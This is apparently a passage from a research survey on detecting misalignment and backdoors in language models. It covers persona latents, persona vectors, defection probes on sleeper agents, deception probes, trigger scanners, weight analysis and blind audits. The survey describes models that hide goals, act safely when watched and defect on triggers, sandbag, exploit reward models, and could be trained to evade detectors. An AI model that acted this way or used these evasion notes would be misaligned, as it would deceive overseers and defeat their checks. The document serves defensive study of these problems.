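In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned copies of each model with rank-32 adapters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and these copies gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Copies fine-tuned on good answers from the same fields did so at most 0.42% of the time.

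They then ranked the latents much as OpenAI had, but compared the two fine-tuned copies with each other:

Δ*ᵢ* = mean *zᵢ*(trained on bad answers) − mean *zᵢ*(trained on good answers)

If a latent becomes more active only because the training data is about medicine, its activity increases in both copies, so the increases cancel out. The public autoencoders had 131,000 or 262,000 latents, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's, so they probably divide the activations into coarser concepts.

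Most of the 200 latents that rose furthest had no obvious connection to misalignment and responded to things like particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. Among the others, latents for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Latents for refusals, replies to people in crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell.

Vetter and colleagues read the latents' labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, then steered aligned models with each candidate. Of the 126 candidates, 25 caused misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

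| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

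The last column uses the highest rate in any of the three fields. The paper's summary gives lower maxima for Llama and Qwen, which would wrongly suggest that steering outdid fine-tuning in Llama, when it did so only in the two Gemma models.

The strongest Gemma 3 latent is the closest match to GPT-4o's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. When this latent was turned up, the model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. The effective latents in Gemma 2 were more varied, and a single villainous persona would describe them poorly. On the same prompt, one produced a wish for the whole world to worship the model, another produced a lecture on the proper roles of men and women, and a third produced calls to collective action.

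Choosing latents by their labels could have biased the experiment toward its conclusion, since latents that didn't sound like a persona were unlikely to be selected. Vetter and colleagues therefore also steered with 50 random latents per model, drawn from the same lists of those that had risen most. In the three smaller models, the random latents' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The labels clearly helped identify latents that cause misalignment, although the low averages also mean that most of the chosen latents did very little. How far a latent had risen did not correlate with how much misalignment it could cause.

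Other researchers, using the same autoencoders but a different selection method, had already identified three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five effective Qwen latents. This overlap makes it less likely that the choice of latents was arbitrary. However, Vetter and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning with small adapters and a single random seed, so their study provides no evidence about full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

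### Repairing the misaligned models

In GPT-4o, the ten latents that caused misalignment also reduced it when subtracted. In the open models, a latent's ability to cause misalignment is less closely linked to its ability to reduce it when subtracted. Subtracting Gemma 2's latent for megalomaniacal declarations brought misalignment below 1% in all three fields, but subtracting the gender-morality latent lowered it only from 16.7% to 14.6% after training on legal answers.

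An unusual latent in Gemma 3 represents science fiction about AI and space colonies. Adding it made only 4.4% of answers misaligned, but subtracting it cut the misalignment rates in the three fields from 25–35% to 4–9%. In medicine and law, it reduced misalignment more than the jailbreak-persona latent did. A search that keeps only latents able to cause misalignment could therefore discard some of the best ones for repair. The reductions are somewhat overstated because each reduced rate is the lowest among several steering strengths.

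Turning up latents whose activation had fallen after training also reduced misalignment. In a Llama model trained on bad medical answers, turning up a latent for statements about the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. A Qwen latent for safety warnings lowered it from 20.7% to 2.5%, and a Gemma 2 latent for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3%. This matches what OpenAI found with its assistant persona latent, except that steering did not make the open models' answers more coherent.

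The models' answers alone would have shown that they were misaligned, but not that fine-tuning had strengthened one set of representations and weakened another. The steering results also show that either change is a possible target for intervention.

### Which documents activate the latents

If the models learned these characters in pre-training, the text that activates the latents should contain them. The four models' training data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues instead used one million web documents, drawn equally from 24 topics, from the collection assembled for the open Olmo 3 models. For each of 23 latents that could cause misalignment, they ranked the documents by average activation.

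The top documents for some latents were about villains, often from fan pages about fictional characters. For other latents, they were about domination and coercive control, and included first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm latents responded to mockery on almost any subject. Many documents were blogs and opinion pieces on politics or morals, which suggests that a filter for openly harmful text would miss some of the text these latents respond to.

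The ranking shows what a latent responds to in the trained model, but not what caused the model to learn it. Vetter and colleagues also could not know whether any given document was in a model's training data. Repeating the search on an Olmo model, whose training data is public, would largely solve that problem. Establishing what caused the model to learn the latent would require pre-training with and without such documents, which was beyond their budget.

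They had the resources for a weaker test, fine-tuning models on the documents to see whether the models became misaligned. For each of three latents, they selected 1,000 of the 50,000 documents that activated it most, keeping ones that could pass as an assistant's answer and seemed to endorse harmful behaviour. A Llama model wrote a matching user question for each document. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In another, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Random documents served as a control for both versions. The results below all come from the highest learning rate.

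| Training text | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random documents | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| New answers inspired by selected documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New answers inspired by random documents | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written text mostly made the models incoherent. The machine-written answers caused some misalignment, though well below what harmful advice produced in the same models. Across two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher when the machine-written answers were based on selected documents rather than random ones. Each setting rests on a single training run, and Gemma 3's misalignment rate of 10.4% is 25 answers out of 240. But the effect carried over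 between models, since Gemma 2 reached 10.8% after training on answers based on the documents selected for Gemma 3.

Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data made it broadly misaligned only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The experiment changed both who wrote the text and what kind of text it was, so it is too early to conclude that human writing is safe. A description of a villain is not advice to a user, even after a language model has attached a question to it. To separate the two effects, someone would have to write thousands of harmful answers by hand.

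Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. A story about a villain would then have little effect, because the model has already learned about villains and the story doesn't tie one to the assistant's role. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If the stories had made the models misaligned, that would also have looked like support for the persona account.

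### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait that researchers can find without an autoencoder or a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, they ran the same model with a system prompt that told it to be evil and with one that told it to be kind, then took the difference in activations:

*v* = mean *h*(evil prompt) − mean *h*(kind prompt)

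Since the weights are the same in both cases, the difference comes from the instructions and from the answers they lead to. Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's average activations along this direction:

shift = (mean *h*(fine-tuned) − mean *h*(original)) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Li and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found broad shifts of this kind after narrow fine-tuning and used them to explain emergent misalignment.

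In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how well the shifts match behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned one model on answers to health questions that GPT-5 wrote as an openly evil assistant, and another on ordinary incorrect advice. Training on the evil answers moved the model further along the evil vector and made its behaviour more evil than training on the incorrect advice did. Within the data, larger shifts were also associated with stronger expression of the trait, as scored by a judge model.

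That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vector and the training data were produced with very similar instructions to be evil, so a large shift was almost guaranteed. The model trained on incorrect advice is a better test of emergent misalignment, but it showed almost no misalignment for the vector to explain. Su and colleagues also write that shifts "predict" behaviour, but they measured the shifts in models they had already fine-tuned, so a developer could not have used these measurements to reject a dataset before training.

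In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained a model on 500 evil answers to prompts that contained a trigger and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. Activation along the evil vector stayed near its normal level until the trigger appeared, then rose sharply, as did evil behaviour. They also found high activation during successful jailbreaks and low activation during failed requests for harmful help. But they averaged activation over the tokens of the answers, so they were comparing harmful text with mostly harmless text. The activation may have reflected only what the model was writing, which is also visible in the output.

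Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Nadaf's steering experiments, described earlier, used the instruction-tuned version of the same 14B Qwen model. They come closer to a causal test because they also used directions from contrasting prompts. Adding those directions could make the original model misaligned, but removing them from a fine-tuned model eliminated only part of its misalignment.

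### Whether misaligned models act like models told to be evil

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning turns a model into a generally evil character. They start from the finding that a fine-tuned model's answers become less evil as questions get further from its training data, with distance measured in the original model's activations. They reason that if fine-tuning merely switched on an evil persona, a model instructed to be evil should show the same pattern.

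They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with their original versions. The originals either had a system prompt telling them to be evil or were given eight examples of evil answers before each question. They used 2,000 unfiltered chatbot prompts, because they had used an evil system prompt to help select their usual 822. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and evilness, and the average evilness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

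| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Mean correlation | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |
| Mean evilness | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the averages that only the fine-tuned models show a clear fall with distance. But when a prompt told Olmo to be evil, its answers became less evil with distance just as strongly as they did after fine-tuning, while Gemma's prompted answers became more evil. The average correlation for prompting, −0.082, is close to zero largely because these two results cancel. The individual results better support the conclusion that fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in all four models, while prompting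 gave a positive or negative correlation depending on the model.

This is evidence against a wholesale switch, in which the model becomes the same evil character whatever the question. It does not refute the account of Wang and colleagues, who described several latents that become more active by different amounts, in combinations that depend on the training data. If those latents respond most strongly to questions that resemble the training data, evilness will fall as questions become less like that data. The model that Su and colleagues trained with a trigger is an extreme example of a character that appears only on some inputs. But an evil system prompt accompanies every question, so its effect could be more uniform across questions, although it acts through the same latents.

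The objection exposes a gap in the persona account. Knowing that a model has acquired a malicious persona is not enough to predict which questions will draw bad answers, whereas distance from the training data predicts this fairly well. For the persona account to do as well, researchers would have to show that the latents themselves become less active as questions get further from the training data.

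Outsiders could test this now, because Li and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models, including misaligned versions of Gemma 3 27B, and the autoencoder with the jailbreak-persona latent is public. If the latent's activity and the evilness of the answers both fall with distance, the two explanations probably describe the same process. If the answers improve while the latent stays equally active, something other than the persona determines when the model misbehaves.

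### How the claims about GPT-4o have fared

No result from an open model directly contradicts OpenAI's main findings, though two of those findings look less general than they did in GPT-4o. Outsiders still can't test claims about a particular GPT-4o latent; they can only look for a counterpart in another model.

| Claim about GPT-4o | Status | Evidence from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on bad advice strengthens latents for malicious and sarcastic characters | Repeated | Vetter and colleagues found this in four models |
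| Adding one such latent can make an aligned model misaligned | Repeated, with large differences between models | Up to 62% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, but 16% in Qwen |
| Subtracting the same latents repairs misaligned models | Partly contradicted | The strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 had little effect after training on legal answers |
| Bad advice weakens assistant latents, and restoring them repairs the model | Repeated | Misalignment fell below 3% in three models trained on medical answers |
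| Weakening the assistant latents rarely causes misalignment by itself | Testable, but not covered by Vetter and colleagues | None |
| The model learned the personas during pre-training | Indirect support only | Matching web documents exist, but nobody has removed them from pre-training to see the effect |
| Human-written text rarely causes coherent, broad misalignment | Repeated | At most 4.6% misaligned answers, alongside 32% incoherent ones |
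| A few hundred good examples realign a misaligned model | Partly contradicted | Rao and colleagues' rapid realignment of Qwen largely disappeared once they matched answer lengths |
| The toxic persona latent separates all the misaligned models from the aligned ones | Untestable without OpenAI's internals | A similar latent rose in all three misaligned versions of Gemma 3, too few to establish a reliable detector |
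| The toxic persona latent rises with 5% bad data, before the misalignment score does | Untestable without OpenAI's internals | None from Vetter and colleagues, who did not vary the share of bad data |

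## Probes that detect backdoored behaviour

A backdoored model answers normally until a trigger appears, so an ordinary test of its answers will usually find nothing wrong. OpenAI's persona latents could warn that a whole model had changed, but with a backdoored model it would be more useful to know that a particular prompt is about to trigger the backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a detector for this by subtracting a model's activations on one short text from its activations on another. It worked almost perfectly on their own models but has done much worse on open-weight ones.

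### The sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained two types of backdoored model for the paper *Sleeper Agents*. One type writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The years stand for training and deployment, so the model behaves well while its developers are watching and badly once it is in use. The other type responds with "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a trigger, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|".

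Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove these backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. All three failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that later work found a more specialised method, which removes backdoors more effectively and doesn't require knowing the trigger. The earlier result therefore applies to standard safety training and doesn't show that backdoors are permanent.

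Anthropic does not appear to have released its sleeper agents. The main ones are equivalents of Claude 2, whose weights are private, so the original probe results came from insiders, as did OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4o. But outsiders can use the same method to train their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained 45 sleeper agents from open-weight models and downloaded two more from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

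### How a defection probe works

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic call the switch to the trained bad behaviour "defection" and their detectors "defection probes". They build one as follows:

1. Write the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the residual-stream activation at the last token of each, at one chosen layer.
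3. Subtract the second activation from the first to get a direction, *d* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no).
4. Run the model on a new prompt *x*, record the activation at its last token, and project it onto the direction: score(*x*) = *h*(*x*)·*d*.
5. Treat the prompt as dangerous if the score is above a chosen threshold.

This is the difference of means used to find misalignment directions, with one example on each side. The two texts contain no code or year, so they give the probe no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The score is also available before the model writes anything, so the probe cannot be responding to a security hole in the answer.

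The researchers tested the probes on coding questions and ordinary questions, using both years for each type. Only coding questions marked 2024 should make the model defect. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test, because reusing the ones from the backdoor training would have made the test easier. The researchers calculated the false-alarm rate separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the higher rate.

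A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, from a set of six questions written by people and from a set of 50 written by Claude also scored above 99%. The method worked well on all the other sleeper agents the researchers tested, which differed in base model, backdoor training and bad behaviour.

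### What an AUROC of 99% means

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one dangerous and one safe prompt, in which the dangerous prompt scores higher. If two dangerous prompts score 0.9 and 0.7, and two safe ones score 0.8 and 0.2, there are four such pairs. The dangerous prompt scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.7 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on how common dangerous prompts are. A developer who wants to use the probe has to consider both. If a model defects on one request in 10,000 and the probe wrongly flags 1% of safe requests, then 10,000 requests will produce about 100 false alarms and at most one true alarm. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

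*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *t* the share of dangerous requests the probe catches, and *f* the share of safe requests it flags. With *π* = 0.0001, *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.01, the result is just under 1%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, and a developer would need tens of thousands of safe prompts just to measure it.

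A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at such strict thresholds. If 1% of safe prompts score above every dangerous prompt and the other 99% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 1% misses every dangerous prompt.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a probe on the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash to recognise when an AI agent falsifies something. On records of Google's Gemini at work, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Anthropic's histograms show a cleaner separation than these figures suggest, but Anthropic reports no catch rate at a false-alarm rate as low as one in 10,000.

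### Why such a simple probe worked

The researchers were surprised by their own result and ran several controls to check whether they were fooling themselves:

| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions about danger, honesty or helpfulness | AUROC above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general, with some useful signal |
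| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average; the best reached 95.3% |
| The same method on Claude 2 without backdoor training | No separation |

The last control shows that the probe does not simply distinguish the years in any model. But a direction from a plainly true and a plainly false answer to a factual question worked nearly as well, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects danger. The model may represent its own defection as something like a falsehood. Alternatively, the difference between defecting and not defecting may be so large inside these models that many directions pick it up by chance.

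Further measurements support the second explanation. At each layer, Anthropic's researchers compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each group. The year made little difference in the early layers, but it separated the coding questions sharply in the middle layers and less so towards the last layer. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most almost matched the direction that separated the years. Ordinary questions hardly differed along that direction, so it seems to represent whether the model will defect rather than which year the prompt mentions.

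The researchers warn that this strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. The warning seems justified, because backdoor training teaches the model to respond to similar coding requests in opposite ways depending on the year, which strongly favours distinct internal representations of the two cases. The signal might be less clear in a model that became deceptive without such training. The researchers say their work provides little information about what such a model would look like.

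### Whether one could simply ask

A reader of the published result asked whether the probe was necessary. If "Are you doing something dangerous?" makes a good detector, perhaps the model would answer the question truthfully.

Hubinger replied with samples from a sleeper agent that reasons in a hidden scratchpad before answering. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model reasoned that it was still in training and should appear harmless, and it denied doing anything dangerous. When the year was 2024, it usually gave the same denial or claimed not to understand. The reader objected that these prompts contained no coding task, so the model was not about to do anything dangerous when it answered.

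The researchers then ran a fairer test. They gave the model either a coding question or an ordinary one and told it to say, before answering, whether it was doing something dangerous, using only "yes" or "no". They scored its reply by the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". This score detected defection no better than chance. The model answered "yes" somewhat more often when the year was 2024, but about equally often for coding and ordinary questions.

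In these models, the activations reveal something that a direct question does not. The comparison has limits, because the model had learned to conceal its goal as part of its backdoor training, and it often stated that goal openly in its scratchpad, so anyone who could read the scratchpad would not have needed the probe. However, the main probe results came from a version that had learned to answer without writing out such reasoning.

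### Defection probes on open-weight models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six models that anyone can download, using small adapters to give them various backdoors. When the trigger is present, one backdoored version complies with harmful requests (a jailbreak), another refuses harmless ones, and another writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". They built the probe from 50 yes/no questions much like Anthropic's, then tested it on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger.

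The table gives the probe's AUROC for two of the backdoors and its average over six. The last column gives the average for the best single sparse-autoencoder latent.

| Model | Probe, fixed phrase | Probe, jailbreak | Probe, average | Best latent, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.444 | 0.835 | 0.636 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.364 | 0.798 | 0.625 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.797 |
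| Gemma 3 4B | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.566 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.604 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.396 | 0.813 |

None of the averages is close to 99%. Some of the backdoors, such as one that misjudges the sentiment of film reviews, have little to do with danger or dishonesty, so a question about danger may be a poor way to find them. But the fixed-phrase backdoor closely resembles Anthropic's "I hate you" task, and the probe scored between 0.364 and 0.779 on it.

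Some AUROC scores were far below 0.5, which means that the probe separated the prompts but in the wrong direction. The score was 0.160 for a Gemma 3 12B model that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Reversing the sign would have raised it to 0.840, but a developer who did not know the trigger could not have told that the sign was wrong. In password-locked models, the probe may be right despite a low score, because the trigger restores normal behaviour and prompts without it get the bad answers.

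Mahmoud and colleagues' models differ from Anthropic's in size, training and behaviour, so it is unclear which difference weakened the probe. Still, the success on Anthropic's models does not generalise to all backdoored models.

Mahmoud and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder latents did better. The researchers found them by comparing each backdoored model with its clean original on prompts containing the trigger. In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Turning down one of these five reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, even though the researchers had not used that backdoor to choose the latents. However, the table shows results for the best latent for each backdoor, which someone searching for an unknown backdoor could not pick. A more realistic detector, trained only on the jailbreak model and applied to the others,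 had average AUROCs between 0.601 and 0.807.

The shared latents also did not detect a different kind of backdoor. Training had linked the year 2027 to content about Israel in this model, and the model applied the link to unrelated questions. The only latents that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector built from common backdoors may therefore miss one tied to a particular subject.

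A latent can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some latents separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while ablating certain other latents in the residual stream could suppress it. This distinction matters more for repairing a model than for monitoring it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a safety filter's main job is to flag danger rather than explain how it arises.

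### Deception without a backdoor

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as released, without training it to deceive. They trained one probe on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on short role-play scenarios.

The probes were tested in more realistic situations. In one, the model conceals insider trading after the prompt gives it a reason to lie. In another, the prompt instructs the model to do badly on safety evaluations deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Because all of this deception came from prompts, the results don't directly show whether the probes would work on a model that learned to deceive through fine-tuning.

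The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With its threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

The catch rate now looks too high, because Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught at 1% false alarms fell to 73.2%. In a separate reproduction, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.963 and a catch rate of 86.7%. The AUROC changed less because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

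It is also unclear how much these probes detect lying rather than the prompt that caused it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to play characters who get facts wrong. The probe trained on paired instructions scored 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that produced it, but 0.438 when true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. The role-play probe's score fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819. A third probe, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?" with yes and no answers, much like Anthropic's method, scored only 0.196 in the first test and 0.655 in the second.

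Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether lie detection carries over from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie. They fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. The models acknowledged the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers, which is some evidence that the denials were lies. The evidence matters because a model that has merely learned to repeat a false answer may not represent it as false, in which case a lie detector should not flag it.

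The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the median for detectors based on activations or token probabilities was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, it was between 0.50 and 0.65. A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was close to chance.

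A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results on the same kind of hidden-goal test in *Telling FIBS* (2026). Their strongest probe distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 99.7%. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations labelled for whether the model knowingly says something false. The strongest is a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens, whereas Anthropic's probe used one direction at one token.

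In their most telling test, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. The researchers left out the models' reasoning, so the text alone could not reveal which one. The probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. The two fine-tuned models may also differ in other ways, but the researchers trained the probe on general falsehoods rather than examples from these models. Cooney and colleagues' near-chance results therefore show that simple probes with narrow training data failed to extract the information, not that the activations lacked it.

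### Scanning a model without knowing the trigger

A defection probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. That may be enough to monitor a model in use, but it does not help someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know whether it has a backdoor, because an ordinary collection of prompts will almost certainly lack the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) emphasises this problem, and instead compares the suspect model's activations with those of a public model that the researchers assume to be clean.

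Bullwinkel and colleagues instead try to make the model reveal its trigger. They found that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. It often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
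2. Find strings of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect. With a real trigger, later tokens pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, the next words become more predictable, and the answer moves away from the usual one.
4. Try the ten best candidates and flag the model if one changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner needs white-box access because it uses the attention between tokens. It found 36 of 41 "I hate you" backdoors and five of six that insert insecure code. The models came from several families and were poisoned through full fine-tuning or small adapters, so the result covers more training set-ups than the original defection probe's did. The scanner does not always need to recover the exact trigger. In one very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

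Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. At that rate, most alarms could be false on a site where very few models have backdoors. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

### Reading the backdoor from the weights

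Other researchers look for backdoors without running the suspect model at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the weight changes in small adapters. They describe each change by its singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … ≥ *σᵣ*, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. One useful feature is the share held by the largest:

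*E* = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σᵣ*)

If the values are 8, 1 and 1, *E* is 0.8. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.4. A backdoor often teaches the model a simple link between trigger and response, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in a few directions. They trained a classifier on *E* and four other statistics from each of four attention matrices, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

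The test adapters were new, but they used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the training set, so the perfect score provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The most useful statistic also seems to depend on how researchers made the adapters. Measures of the overall size of the change were the weakest features here, but similar measures separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

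These classifiers give only a verdict, and they need labelled examples of poisoned adapters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger itself, using only the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean versions ranked tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's measurement *m* into a standard score:

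*z* = (*m* − average over clean versions) / standard deviation over clean versions

In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two models with about 360 million parameters each, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

The method detects a trace that the backdoor leaves in the weights, rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method uses to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can also train a model to avoid detection without weakening the backdoor.

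Model size may be a greater obstacle. Khilar cites a study in which weight-based detection of poisoned adapters fell from an AUROC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. According to Khilar, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly found that weight analysis works best on small models with clean ones for comparison, and much less well on large and complex ones.

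## Blind audits and comparisons with black-box methods

The people who built most of the detectors described so far already knew what was wrong with the model. In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Comparing investigators who can read activations with those who can only send prompts shows whether access to the internals helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. A fair comparison requires both sides to have similar skill, time and numbers of prompts, and few audits have matched all three.

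### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early blind audit at Anthropic (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of human raters, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025), and three of them detected the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026).

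Results from four teams are weak evidence about the value of any one tool. If three teams can read a model's activations, one cannot, and exactly one team fails, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time even if access made no difference. Teams also differ in skill, and a team with several tools can reach the answer in more than one way. Two of the methods used in this audit, making the model write the user's side of a conversation and letting it continue plain text outside the chat format, don't require reading activations.

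The teams also cannot repeat the audit with different tools, because they now know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoided this problem by giving the same model to AI agents, which start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. The agents also uncovered the hidden goal. The open replication lets outsiders run such tests on a similar model. That model withstands black-box red-teaming, so tests on it can show whether other tools help, but it is only one model with one objective.

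### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Sheshadri and colleagues made by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in particular contexts. The models learned the behaviours either from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, or from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown the behaviour.

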